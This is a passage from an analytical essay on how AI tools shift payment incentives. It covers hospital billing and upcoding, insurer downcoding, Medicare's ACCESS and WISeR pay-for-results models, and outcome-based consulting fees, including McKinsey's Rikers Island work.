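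The evidence that AI caused the increase is much weaker. Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals used AI coding tools and inferred the connection from the timing. More than a quarter of the rise in complex coding at the fast-growing hospitals had happened by early 2023, a period they treat as before significant AI use. Hospitals were also moving stays into higher-paying tiers long before that, when people did the coding.

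BCBSA's own staff are fairly careful about this. Luke Chalker, who runs its data science, told CNBC that several factors affect coding and that AI was "playing a role". Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, said there may be "an element of correct coding" but thought overbilling more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). BCBSA was bolder in its headline figures, suggesting in March that aggressive, AI-enabled coding might account for about $2.3 billion in spending nationwide, most of it for outpatient care.

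### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association (AHA) told CNBC that BCBSA's analysis lacked the context needed to judge these tools. The hospitals' explanation, given in AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), is that Americans are getting older and have more chronic disease, and that simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, which leaves hospitals with the sicker patients. AHA also says that coding rules have changed and that AI helps hospitals follow them more accurately. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), companies that sell the software likewise say it corrects years of incomplete records.

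Ageing probably explains some of the slow rise across all hospitals, but it can't easily explain why anaemia after childbirth tripled in three years at some hospitals and barely changed at others. The AHA points out that the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are, rose by about 5 per cent between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals' coded diagnoses determine that index, so more aggressive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

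The hospitals' defence is stronger on transfusions. A coding specialist writing in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* questions BCBSA's use of transfusions to test whether the anaemia was real. Doctors treat milder anaemia with iron or repeat the blood test, and a hospital may code a condition that its staff only monitored. The lack of transfusions therefore suggests that the additional cases were mild, but not that the hospitals invented them.

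### Correcting underbilling or overbilling

Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate and that hospitals used to miss them. Others, he said, are real but "clinically just don't really matter". These don't fit either side's account well. A hospital that records mild anaemia, for example, is telling the truth, but it receives a payment meant to cover additional care that the patient didn't need.

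More accurate records can make prices wrong even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose a hospital receives $8,000 for a simple stay and $12,000 for a complex one, and codes 50 of its 100 patients as complex, earning $1 million. If software then finds a minor secondary diagnosis in ten more patients, the hospital earns $1.04 million for the same care. An insurer could offset the increase by cutting both prices by 3.8 per cent, and Medicare made cuts for this reason after introducing more detailed payment groups in the late 2000s. But a hospital that still coded 50 patients as complex would then lose about $38,000, so it would have to buy the software to keep up.

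To find out how much of the increase is overbilling, independent reviewers could recode a random sample of visits and hospital stays from before and after a hospital adopted AI, without knowing the dates or what the hospital had billed. If the hospital used to underbill, the reviewers' codes would be higher than the hospital's for the earlier cases and about the same for the later ones. If the reviewers agreed with the earlier bills but chose lower codes for the later cases, the increase was overbilling. Reviewers who see only the finished notes could miss overbilling, though, because the AI wrote the later notes.

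For office visits, auditors could listen to what the doctor and patient said. Trilliant Health notes that AI scribes leave a digital record of each visit, including its length, which would make claims easier to audit. This works only if health systems keep the recordings and let outsiders hear them. Auditors should also count how often the software recommends a lower code than the doctor would have chosen, since this should happen regularly if the tool was built for accuracy and rarely if it was built to raise revenue.

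A randomized rollout would separate the effect of AI from other changes. A health system could introduce the software in a randomly chosen half of its clinics and in the rest a year later. Ageing patients and new coding rules would affect both halves equally. If the clinics with AI billed visits at higher levels than the others but ordered no more tests, treatments or follow-up visits, the software would be changing the bills but not the care. The audit would still be needed to determine whether the old bills or the new ones were right.

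AI scribes probably raise billing for office visits somewhat, but nobody has yet shown how much of the increase is unjustified. For hospital stays, overbilling looks likely at some of the hospitals with the fastest growth, but how much AI contributed is still uncertain.

### Automatic downcoding

Insurers are already acting, before better evidence is available. HealthLeaders quotes the chief executive of Elevance Health, a large insurer, telling investors that the company was "very aggressively addressing the higher coding intensity". One method is downcoding, or paying a claim at a lower level than the doctor or hospital billed.

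According to the AHA, some insurers do this with automated rules and without reading the patient's record. For instance, software can flag a level 4 visit for a sore throat as implausible from the claim alone, and the insurer then pays for level 3. The doctor has to appeal and send in the record to get the rest of his fee. The AHA says insurers often reverse their decisions on appeal. It also accuses them of hypocrisy, since some face accusations that they exaggerate their members' illnesses to get higher payments from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to standard Medicare.

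Chalker told CNBC that a qualified clinician reviews every clinical denial by a Blue Cross company. That may not address the AHA's complaint, because an insurer can reduce a payment without denying that the patient needed the care.

Downcoding can pay off for the insurer even when the original bill was correct. Suppose the insurer cuts the payment for a visit by $30, and an appeal takes $20 of staff time and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The doctor can expect to recover $18, so he is better off accepting the cut. If AI lowers the cost of an appeal to $5, he will appeal every time, and the insurer will want its own AI to handle the appeals. Whaley calls this an "administrative arms race" and points out that neither side's tools have anything to do with patient care. Hughes (2026) reports in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* that Medicare's administrator,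 Mehmet Oz, also expects AI to "turbocharge" billing and raise costs at first, though he thinks the long-term savings will be worth it.

Crude rules may encourage the padding they are supposed to stop. If the insurer's software looks only at the diagnoses on the claim, a doctor can get past it by listing more of them, which his AI scribe can supply. A doctor who spent half an hour on one difficult problem, and listed only that, would lose $30. Auditing the records of doctors whose billing rises unusually fast would be fairer but would cost more per claim.

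Insurers could avoid the argument over levels by paying one price for most visits. In 2018 CMS decided to pay a single rate for levels 2 to 4, starting in 2021, but it dropped the plan before it took effect. If insurers paid $110 for each of these visits, a doctor would gain nothing from a more impressive note, and an insurer would have no level to lower. But the doctor would earn as much for a sore throat as for a patient with diabetes, heart failure and depression. The doctor would then have good reason to fill the day with simple cases, or to ask the sicker patient to come back three times.

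## Medicare's payments for results: ACCESS and WISeR

In 2026 Medicare began two tests that pay for results instead of services or hours worked. Under ACCESS, which started in July, organisations treat people with chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, and Medicare holds back half of the payment until it knows how many patients improved. Under WISeR, which started in January, technology companies use AI to review doctors' requests for certain procedures, and they earn a share of what Medicare saves on procedures it doesn't pay for.

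### How ACCESS pays

CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* describes a voluntary ten-year test in Original Medicare, the government-run alternative to Medicare Advantage. Patients enrol with an organisation, which manages their care for 12 months using whatever mix of clinicians, connected devices and software it chooses. One of CMS's examples is a pain programme in which AI guides the exercises and a physical therapist supervises.

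CMS pays these organisations a fixed yearly amount per patient. It thought that letting them bill for each activity without the usual minimum times would be expensive, because software can carry out far more billable activities than a doctor can. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the payment amounts that apply until the end of 2027.

| Conditions | First year | Later years |
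|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, or two of: high cholesterol, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Diabetes, moderate kidney disease or artery disease | $420 | $210 |
| Chronic muscle or joint pain | $180 | None |
| Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

Medicare pays 80 per cent of these amounts and the patient owes the rest, although an organisation may waive the patient's share if it does so for everyone. For high blood pressure, Medicare's share is $288 in the first year, or $24 a month. That pays for 24 minutes of a nurse's time each month at $60 an hour, so most organisations will need software to do much of the routine work.

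The monthly payments stop once Medicare has paid half of its share. After the patient's year ends, CMS calculates the percentage of the organisation's patients who met all their targets. If at least 50 per cent did, CMS pays the other half. If fewer did, it reduces the total payment in proportion, but never by more than half.

### A year of blood pressure treatment in dollars

Each patient's target depends on their starting measurement. In CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026), a patient whose systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading) starts at 152 has to lower it by 15 points, to 137. One who starts at 140 has to get below 130, and one who starts at 126 has to stay below 130.

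He must also either lose 5 per cent of his weight or finish the year below the obesity threshold without having gained more than 5 per cent. An obese patient who brings his blood pressure under control but doesn't lose weight counts as a failure, because CMS gives no credit for meeting only some of the targets. If 70 per cent of patients met each target, and the two results were independent, only 49 per cent would meet both.

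This table shows what Medicare would pay three organisations for each first-year patient with high blood pressure.

| Patients who met every target | Paid during the year | Paid afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $144 | $144 | $288 |
| 40% | $144 | $86.40 | $230.40 |
| 20% | $144 | $0 | $144 |

With 1,000 patients, the organisation at 55 per cent earns $288,000 and the one at 40 per cent earns $230,400. The one at 20 per cent would earn $115,200 if its payment fell in full proportion, but the limit on deductions leaves it with $144,000. CMS can expel organisations that perform this poorly.

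CMS makes a different deduction when patients get similar care elsewhere, such as a first visit to a dietitian or another company's blood pressure monitoring. An organisation loses nothing if at least 90 per cent of its patients don't use the services on CMS's list. If only 80 per cent don't, it earns 80/90 of the full amount, or $256 per patient. This deduction can't exceed 25 per cent, and CMS applies only the larger of the two deductions, so the organisation with a 40 per cent success rate would still get $230.40. The rule stops Medicare from paying twice, but it gives an organisation a reason to discourage patients from seeing a dietitian they need, although they remain free to go.

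The 50 per cent threshold makes some patients worth far more to an organisation than others. If it has 1,000 patients and a success rate between 25 and 50 per cent, each additional success raises its income by $576, twice what Medicare pays for a patient's whole year. Above 50 per cent, further successes add no income. An organisation that expects to reach 55 per cent can therefore ignore the patients who are hardest to help and lose no money.

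CMS has two remedies for this. It plans to publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were, in a directory for patients and referring doctors. It also intended from the start to raise the threshold over time, but has fixed it at 50 per cent until the end of 2027. A higher threshold would sustain the incentive for longer, but would also give organisations more reason to avoid taking on difficult patients.

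### Who takes the readings

The organisation whose payment depends on the patient's improvement also reports the patient's starting point. It must send the first blood pressure reading within 60 days of enrolment, and it can send the final one between 90 days before the end of the year and 60 days after. An organisation that monitors patients at home could therefore exaggerate the improvement by choosing a high first reading and a low final one.

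Suppose a patient's true average stays at 140 all year, and his daily figure varies around it with a standard deviation of 6 points. The highest of ten daily figures will typically be about 149 and the lowest of ten about 131. An organisation that reported the highest as his starting figure and the lowest as his final one would show a fall of 18 points, enough to meet the target, without having treated him.

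CMS has made it difficult to invent blood pressure readings. The reported figure must be the average of at least three readings from a validated upper-arm cuff that transmits them automatically. Organisations have to keep records of how they took each measurement, and CMS can audit them and demand its money back. They must also report blood pressure every quarter. These reports don't affect payment, but a patient who starts at 149, stays near 140 all year and finishes at 131 should attract an auditor's attention.

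Among the other measures, cholesterol and blood sugar results are hard to fake because they come from accredited laboratories or approved devices. But patients can report their own weight, and the scores for depression, anxiety and pain come from questionnaires. CMS forbids organisations to change the wording or layout of the questions, but it can't stop a coach from influencing patients' answers by telling them what a good result would mean for the programme.

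CMS has also relaxed one safeguard. The Request for Applications required end-of-year results even from patients who had met their targets earlier, to make sure the improvement lasted. Under the later rules, an organisation can report success up to 90 days early for blood pressure and up to 180 days early for depression or pain. It must keep sending measurements to receive the remaining monthly payments, but a relapse no longer cancels the success. The change matters most for depression, which often comes and goes.

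Even accurate measurements will exaggerate what the organisations achieve, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst and many would have improved anyway. CMS can estimate the overall effect because it randomly assigns about one in ten eligible applicants to a comparison group that can't join for a year, an unusually strong design for a Medicare test. But this estimate won't change what any one organisation earns, so Medicare will still pay for patients who would have recovered on their own.

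### Which patients enrol

Medicare pays the same $288 for a patient whose blood pressure starts at 131 and needs to fall 2 points as for one who starts at 150 and needs to fall 15. Organisations may advertise directly to patients, so a company could look for people with slightly raised blood pressure, perhaps through fitness apps. But setting targets relative to the starting point protects the patients with the highest blood pressure. Someone who starts at 180 needs to get down only to 165, so treating them successfully isn't much harder than treating someone who starts at 150.

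Several rules limit case selection after that. An organisation has to treat all of a patient's conditions within the group. It can't refuse everyone with a particular condition, and it needs CMS's approval to add its own medical exclusions. Patients who quit or stop responding still count as failures, so an organisation gains nothing by driving them away. But CMS excludes many of the sickest people, including those with severe heart failure, advanced kidney disease or serious dementia, so good results in ACCESS wouldn't show that the approach works for them.

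An organisation's targets also depend on its patients' diagnoses. A patient with diagnosed high cholesterol has a cholesterol target, while for other patients the organisation only has to submit a first test. It could therefore make success easier by leaving high cholesterol undiagnosed, whereas hospitals gain when coding software records more diagnoses. The compulsory first test is a good safeguard because it lets CMS see when a patient with a high result has no diagnosis.

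Referrals create another weakness. For the two groups of heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, the Request for Applications allowed an organisation to receive the full first-year payment for a patient who already met every target, if another clinician had referred the patient. That clinician can also bill Medicare about $30 for reviewing the patient's progress, up to roughly $100 a year. The organisation has to name the clinician on its claim, and federal law bans kickbacks, but both would still profit from enrolling such a patient.

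The largest gap may be the cost of drugs, which Medicare pays for separately. An organisation could meet the weight target by prescribing a drug that costs Medicare many times more than $288 a year. It could also overprescribe blood pressure drugs, which can make older patients dizzy and cause falls. CMS says it will monitor claims for overtreatment and remove organisations that persist. Its evaluation will also help, because it uses a comparison group and covers Medicare's spending as well as patients' health.

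### Expansion before results

More than 150 organisations had won places in ACCESS by April 2026, and PALTmed (2026) reported that most of them had never served Medicare patients. In *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*, O'Reilly put the number at nearly 200 when the test began. NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026) reported that CMS was sending Medicare patients letters about ACCESS in November.

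CMS announced a large expansion of ACCESS in September. It will add heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease), substance use disorders and support for quitting tobacco from spring 2027, according to *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026). It will also pay for longer treatment of muscle and joint pain. *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* (Landi, 2026) reports that officials want other insurers to adopt similar payments.

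The expansion came about ten weeks after the first patients could enrol, so CMS had no results to base it on. Final blood pressure figures for those patients may not arrive until September 2027. The companies' interest shows that some think they can make money at these prices. They could do this by treating patients cheaply and well, or by enrolling people who are easy to treat, and nobody can tell yet which is more common.

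### WISeR and the price of a refusal

WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, by contrast, targets care that Medicare may be paying for unnecessarily. Original Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation, which is approval before treatment. According to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*, less than 1 per cent of spending on doctors' and outpatient services was subject to it in 2023. WISeR extends it to more than a dozen kinds of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

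CMS picked six technology companies, one for each state, to review the requests. Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) explains that a doctor may skip the request, but Medicare then reviews the claim before deciding whether to pay. The rules on what Medicare covers haven't changed, so in theory the companies only apply them more consistently.

WISeR's companies are paid unusually, because Medicare's regional contractors, which normally process claims, get the cost of their reviews whatever they decide. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which found that WISeR calculates companies' pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". According to the National Law Review, the saving is the number of unpaid requests multiplied by what Medicare has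 historically paid for that service in the region. CMS then takes a discount, applies the company's percentage and adjusts the result for accuracy and speed.

Suppose a procedure costs Medicare $1,000 on average and the company receives 10 per cent of the saving (the percentage is invented). The company earns $100 for refusing a request and nothing for approving one. The formula counts a refusal as a saving whether the procedure was useless or badly needed. In the terms used for a contract review, a refusal is an output, and avoiding waste without harming patients is the outcome Medicare wants.

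One argument for giving the reviewer a financial stake is that doctors in Original Medicare earn more when they do more, while a contractor that only recovers its costs gains nothing by finding an unnecessary operation. CMS cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste. But rewarding the reviewer for refusals doesn't cancel out the doctor's incentive to operate, and the two may disagree more often while the patient waits.

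CMS requires a human clinician to review every refusal, though a rushed clinician may mostly just confirm the software's answer. A company also loses its payment if the patient wins an appeal, or if the doctor resubmits the request and gets approval within 120 days. Companies with poor quality scores earn less. Federal Budget IQ reports that CMS will also monitor adverse events, hospital stays, deaths and patients' use of alternative procedures.

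A company loses its payment for a wrong refusal only if a doctor or patient contests it. In Medicare Advantage, where insurers use prior authorisation widely, KFF reported that patients and doctors appealed only about 12 per cent of refusals in 2023 but won about 82 per cent of those appeals. If WISeR followed that pattern, a company that refused 100 requests would lose its $100 on about 10 of them and keep $9,000. Resubmitting a request is easier than appealing, so the company might lose more.

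### WISeR's first months

WISeR had a chaotic start. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for CMS's records and released about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen (2026), writing for EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the records show widespread delays and denials and reports of harm to patients. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, highlights 5,944 denials and a wait of 83 days. The number of denials doesn't show how many were wrong, and the 83-day wait may be exceptional.

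Letters that EFF released in October are more informative because CMS wrote them. Hanson reports that CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter in early February, some for up to 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters by late February. CMS told the Washington company that it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions", and threatened to withhold payments from the Ohio company because its online portal was still not working.

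The New Jersey and Arizona companies mostly blamed a rushed start, and some of these problems have probably eased since. Waits can still be long even when a company eventually approves a procedure. In an April survey, 16 Washington hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The hospitals oppose the scheme and have an interest in reporting long waits, but their account fits CMS's letters. The letters don't show whether any patient lost needed care.

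WISeR seems to have reduced the number of procedures. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises an October *JAMA* study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country over WISeR's first six months.

| Change in use | WISeR states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
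| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% |
| Other services that need approval | −22% | −4% |
| Services CMS planned to include but didn't | −2% | +5% |

If doctors in the six states had been cutting back for some other reason, the services in the last row should have fallen sharply too, but the difference was not statistically significant. The records include patients who aren't in Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may be larger than the table shows.

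Neprash and Barnett couldn't tell whether the missing procedures would have helped anyone. They also found that the effect faded in the second quarter. Perhaps doctors learned how to get requests approved, or some patients waited out the backlog and had their injections later, in which case part of the early saving was only a delay.

Some of the drop presumably came from doctors who stopped submitting requests. The companies earn nothing from those cases, because their pay depends on the requests and claims they turn down. They would earn more if doctors kept sending weak requests, so they have little reason to explain clearly what Medicare will accept.

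WISeR's savings may be modest. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* reports that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the services covered, and that rising prices drove most of the growth in spending. Reviewing requests doesn't lower prices. CMS has separately standardised its payments for skin substitutes nationwide, which could save more money without delaying anyone's treatment.

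Congress may end the test early. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the test to Congress before it took effect. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would ban funding for it, but the bill stalled. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal. Opponents will have another chance to block funding when the temporary law that now funds the government expires on 11 December.

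### What earlier payments for results achieved

Medicine has tried measuring results many times, and risk adjustment has often failed to prevent gaming. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. Bevan and Hood had only anecdotes about surgeons avoiding risky patients, but in 2003 David Dranove and colleagues found strong evidence of it by comparing elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. Once the states published the rates, surgeons operated on healthier patients, spending rose, and sicker patients did worse. The rates were already adjusted for risk, so surgeons apparently didn't trust the adjustment to protect them.

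ACCESS has a similar weakness, because its public directory will also rely on risk adjustment. But its patients have less severe conditions than people who need heart surgery, and an organisation can fail with half of them and still be paid in full. One difficult patient is therefore a much smaller risk to an ACCESS organisation than to a surgeon with a 2 per cent death rate.

Hospitals can also make results look better by recording more illness. Since 2012 Medicare has cut payments, now by up to 3 per cent, to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days. Suppose 20 per cent of a hospital's patients return, as Medicare expects. If the hospital records more of their other illnesses and the expected rate rises to 22 per cent, it appears to do 9 per cent better than expected, although just as many patients return. Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues estimated in 2018 that changes in recording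 accounted for more than half of the apparent improvement in return rates. Some of the extra recording was innocent, because Medicare had begun to accept more diagnoses on each claim shortly before the cuts began.

Medicare Advantage shows how much such recording can cost. Medicare pays these private plans more for members with more diagnosed conditions, so the plans search members' records and visit their homes to find more conditions. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated in March 2025 that the plans' more intensive recording of diagnoses would add about $40 billion to Medicare's costs that year. ACCESS avoids this by paying a flat amount within each group of conditions. An extra diagnosis earns an organisation nothing unless it moves the patient into a higher-paying group, and it may give the organisation another target to meet.

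The closest precedent for ACCESS is a British scheme that, from 2004, tied a substantial part of family doctors' income to meeting targets, including one for the share of patients whose blood pressure was under control. Doctors could exclude patients for whom the target was unsuitable. If 65 of a practice's 100 patients met the target and full payment required 70 per cent, the practice could qualify by excluding eight of the 35 who missed it, since 65 out of 92 is just over 70 per cent.

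Hugh Gravelle and colleagues found in 2010 that some Scottish practices did this, excluding more patients when they had fallen short of the level for full payment. The damage seems to have been limited, since Tim Doran and colleagues found that the typical English practice excluded only about 5 per cent of patients in 2005/06. ACCESS is stricter, because an organisation can't remove a patient from the calculation as unsuitable after enrolment. But an ACCESS company can choose where to look for patients, whereas British practices looked after nearly everyone in their area.

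The most favourable evidence comes from accountable care organisations, groups of doctors and hospitals that take responsibility for all of a patient's Medicare costs. If those costs stay below a target and the group meets quality standards, it keeps part of the difference. LaPointe (2026), in *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth*, reports that the main programme saved Medicare $2.5 billion in 2025, its best result so far. ACO REACH, a smaller programme that ends this year, saved $988 million in 2024, up from almost $695 million the year before, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Soon-to-expire ACO REACH generates more savings for Medicare*.

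These figures compare spending with targets that CMS sets, so they may partly reflect generous targets. Michael McWilliams and colleagues compared the groups' patients with similar patients elsewhere and found smaller savings. In 2015, groups run by doctors saved Medicare about $256 million after bonuses, and groups that included hospitals saved it nothing. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, also calls the record of such payments mixed, and thinks one important reason is that many practices lack the data and technology to do well.

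An accountable care organisation that refuses useful treatment may have to bear the cost if the patient ends up in hospital. A WISeR company that refuses a nerve stimulator, however, keeps its share of the device's price even if the patient later needs an expensive operation. CMS says it will monitor what happens to these patients, but the savings formula does not account for it.

CMS could fix this by paying the companies a set fee for each review and having independent doctors check a random sample of both approvals and refusals. Companies that made too many mistakes in either direction would lose money. Medicare would have to pay for the checks, and the companies would bear less of the financial risk, but they would no longer earn more by refusing requests.

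## Consulting fees tied to client results

Management consultants sometimes charge a share of what they save a client, as WISeR's companies do with Medicare. But a consultant can negotiate how to measure the saving, and a small change in the baseline can affect the fee more than months of good work. Most consulting fees still depend on the size of the team and the length of the project, and AI can reduce both.

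### Eight consultants for twelve weeks

A consulting firm usually prices a project by estimating how many people the work will need and for how long. According to City AM's *AI is driving McKinsey’s business model and talent overhaul*, the firm traditionally charged more if the work took longer than estimated. Even a single price for the whole project is usually based on expected hours.

HFS Research's *Stop buying AI like labor*, which draws on a 2026 survey of 304 large companies, gives the example of a financial company buying help with regulatory reports. The proposal covers eight consultants for twelve weeks, although AI will do much of the analysis in hours. At $400 an hour and 40 hours a week, the consultants would cost about $1.54 million. If three consultants could check the AI's work and explain it to the client in four weeks, they would cost $192,000 at the same rate and hours.

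Few projects will shrink that much. According to Hunt Scanlon Media's *McKinsey Continues to Deliver Value; It Just Charges Differently for it Now* (2025), McKinsey's staff report saving up to 30 per cent of the time they spend finding and summarising information, which is only part of a project. Clients still expect some of the saving. In HFS's survey, 74 per cent thought AI-led services should cost less, and the average expected cut was 19 per cent.

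When a consulting firm's fee depends on results, the firm keeps the money it saves by using AI. Suppose a client agrees to pay $1.5 million if a project meets its target, and AI cuts the firm's costs from $1 million to $300,000. If the project meets the target, the firm's profit is $1.2 million instead of $500,000, and the client has no billed hours to dispute. A firm may therefore favour results-based fees because its costs are falling, and not only because it is confident in its advice.

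### What the firms report

Michael Birshan, who runs McKinsey's British business, said at a London media event on 4 November 2025 that the firm was "doing more performance-based arrangements", according to Financial News' *AI will overhaul consulting fees, McKinsey says*. About a quarter of its global fees came from them. Business Insider's *AI is reshaping how McKinsey makes money* reports that most of the fee under these contracts depends on performance, but some fixed costs remain. If, for instance, 70 per cent of each such fee depended on results, McKinsey would have 17.5 per cent of its fees at risk rather than 25.

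A person familiar with the matter gave City AM a higher figure, saying that performance-based bonuses made up roughly a third of what clients paid. The two figures may cover different dates or different parts of the fee, and neither comes from audited accounts. McKinsey's Kate Smaje told Business Insider that results-based pricing existed before AI, so AI cannot explain all of this income. She argued that this pricing suits the large AI projects clients now want.

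News reports often put McKinsey's figure next to figures from its two main rivals, BCG and Bain, that measure revenue by type of work rather than by how clients pay. The Miami Herald's *AI is forcing McKinsey, BCG, Bain to rethink consulting fees* reports that Bain gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from work involving AI and other technology, and that BCG expected AI work to provide about 40 per cent of its revenue in 2026. A firm can bill that work by the week like any other project. Among the large accounting firms, EY has talked of "service-as-software", in which clients would pay for outcomes instead of hours, but this is a prediction about the industry and doesn't show how much EY earns this way.

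Outside McKinsey, such fees seem rare. *方法论没有死，价格死了* (roughly, "the method isn't dead, the price is"; 李, 2026) cites figures from TSIA, an American association of technology and service companies. In these figures, results-based fees average 3 per cent of professional services revenue, with a median of zero. The article also describes a joint venture that McKinsey and Amazon's cloud business formed in January 2026, which charges by results for projects worth more than $1 billion, a size few consulting firms get.

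Surveys of buyers give much higher figures. In HFS's survey, 39 per cent had used outcome-based pricing in the previous two years, and Forrester's *Which Technology Service Providers Are Strategic To The Enterprise?* puts the share above half. These figures are compatible with TSIA's, because a company with one results-based contract and 49 hourly ones still counts as a user. Among buyers of customer-service work, only 5 per cent told HFS that their main contract was based on outcomes or shared gains, although 76 per cent were open to the idea (HFS Research's *CX buyers want outcome-based pricing, yet their contracts still pay for effort*).

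The main obstacle seems to be measurement. TSIA's Thomas Lah advises firms to avoid results-based fees unless they know what the work will cost them, can agree with the client on what counts as finished, and know what the client spends on the problem today. According to 李, fewer than 10 per cent of firms record the client's current spending before they start.

### How the baseline decides the fee

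A results-based contract has to name a target, such as lower operating costs, and a baseline to measure it against. It also needs a measurement date and someone to certify the result. Many contracts guarantee the consultant a minimum fee (a floor), and some set a maximum (a cap).

Suppose a company with operating costs of $100 million a year agrees to pay a consultant 10 per cent of whatever he saves. A year later its costs are $90 million. But they would have fallen by $4 million anyway because an expensive lease was about to end, so the consultant saved $6 million. The table shows his fee under three baselines, including one from an earlier year when costs were unusually high.

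| Baseline | Fee if costs fall to $90m | Fee if the consultant achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| $96m (costs without the consultant) | $600,000 | $0 |
| $100m (last year's costs) | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| $104m (an unusually expensive year) | $1,400,000 | $800,000 |

The consultant's work adds $600,000 to his fee in every row. The wrong baseline adds money he did nothing to earn, which costs the client a lot but doesn't reduce his effort. The baseline does affect his effort if the contract instead pays a lump sum for cutting costs by 8 per cent. To earn it, he has to save almost $7.7 million if the baseline is $96 million, but only $320,000 if it is $104 million, because costs would have fallen to $96 million without him.

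Errors can also favour the client. If inflation would have raised costs from $100 million to $103 million, a consultant who got them down to $90 million saved $13 million, but measuring against last year's costs credits him with only $10 million.

A floor and a cap limit the damage from a bad baseline, but they weaken the incentive. With a floor of $300,000, a consultant who doubts that he can save more than $3 million gains nothing by trying. With a cap of $1.2 million, he has no reason to look for savings beyond $12 million. But the cap would have cut the overpayment in the table's last row by $200,000.

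The measurement date matters because some savings don't last. A consultant could cut $3 million from maintenance in the first year and collect $300,000 for it, leaving the client with $5 million of repairs in the third year. Measuring costs after three years would catch this, but by then new products, new managers and the economy would also have affected costs. In the standard model of incentive pay, the consultant's share of the savings should be smaller when the measure is noisier.

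AI makes the right baseline harder to find. A client's own staff may be using AI to cut costs while the consultant is there, and nobody knows how much they would have saved on their own. Last year's costs become a worse guide as the tools improve. One solution is for the consultant to start in a random half of the client's warehouses. If costs fall by 10 per cent there and by 4 per cent in the others, the client pays for the 6-point difference. This wouldn't work for advice on a merger, which happens only once.

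There is little evidence that results-based fees lead to better advice. In December 2024, Source Global Research surveyed 150 executives who buy consulting. Its report *Pricing* (2025) found that clients believed results-based contracts led to better results because the firm had more at stake. But when they rated the value firms had delivered, no type of contract did significantly better than the others. One head of procurement liked value-based pricing but worried that consultants would steer their conclusions towards whatever raised the fee.

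### Violence at Rikers Island

McKinsey's work at Rikers Island, New York City's main jail complex, shows how unreliable measured results can be even when consultant and client agree on the figures. The city hired the firm in 2014 to reduce violence there. In December 2019 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published an investigation based on interviews with 36 people and more than 10,000 pages of records.

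McKinsey's contract began at $1.8 million and grew through extensions to $27.5 million. The fee was not formally a share of any result, but the mayor's office approved a $7.5 million extension because the early results looked good, so McKinsey had a financial interest in them.

Those results came from "Restart" units, where the jail tested the firm's ideas. A McKinsey algorithm estimated each inmate's risk of violence and spread the high-risk inmates across housing units. By July 2015 there were eight Restart units with about 250 inmates. In their first few months, the Restart units for higher-security inmates had one violent incident, while unreformed units had 32 over a similar period.

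However, jail officials had removed inmates they expected to cause trouble and replaced them with more compliant ones from a list that McKinsey supplied. In one email, which several consultants received, a guard marked which gang members on the list were acceptable. Joseph Ponte, who then ran the city's jails, later testified that "we did that, so that wasn't news". He said they had chosen inmates very carefully because they wanted the new process to succeed.

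This was case selection, which surgeons and lawyers also practise, but here it affected a trial meant to test whether the method worked. Seven current and former senior officials said it continued after McKinsey handed over the selection of inmates. After one rise in violence, managers barred 18- to 21-year-olds, who were more prone to violence, from the Restart units in one jail. Document metadata showed that a McKinsey consultant had helped produce the memo. City Hall said the ban was part of a wider change in how it handled young inmates.

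Errors in McKinsey's spreadsheets also inflated the baseline rate of violence by 10 to 15 per cent, according to City Hall. Officials were telling the public that violence in the Restart units was more than 70 per cent lower than in similar units. After correcting for the inflated baseline, a 70 per cent difference would still be 66 or 67 per cent. The selection of inmates was therefore probably the more serious problem, but nobody can correct for it without knowing how violent the excluded inmates would have been.

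McKinsey defended the programme, saying violence had fallen substantially compared with "comparably classified inmate populations". A spokesman denied that its consultants had taken part in, or known of, any effort to skew the figures improperly. The firm acknowledged that the first units had excluded potentially unruly inmates, but said this was only to give the consultants time to refine their approach. City Hall also denied manipulation and stood by the results.

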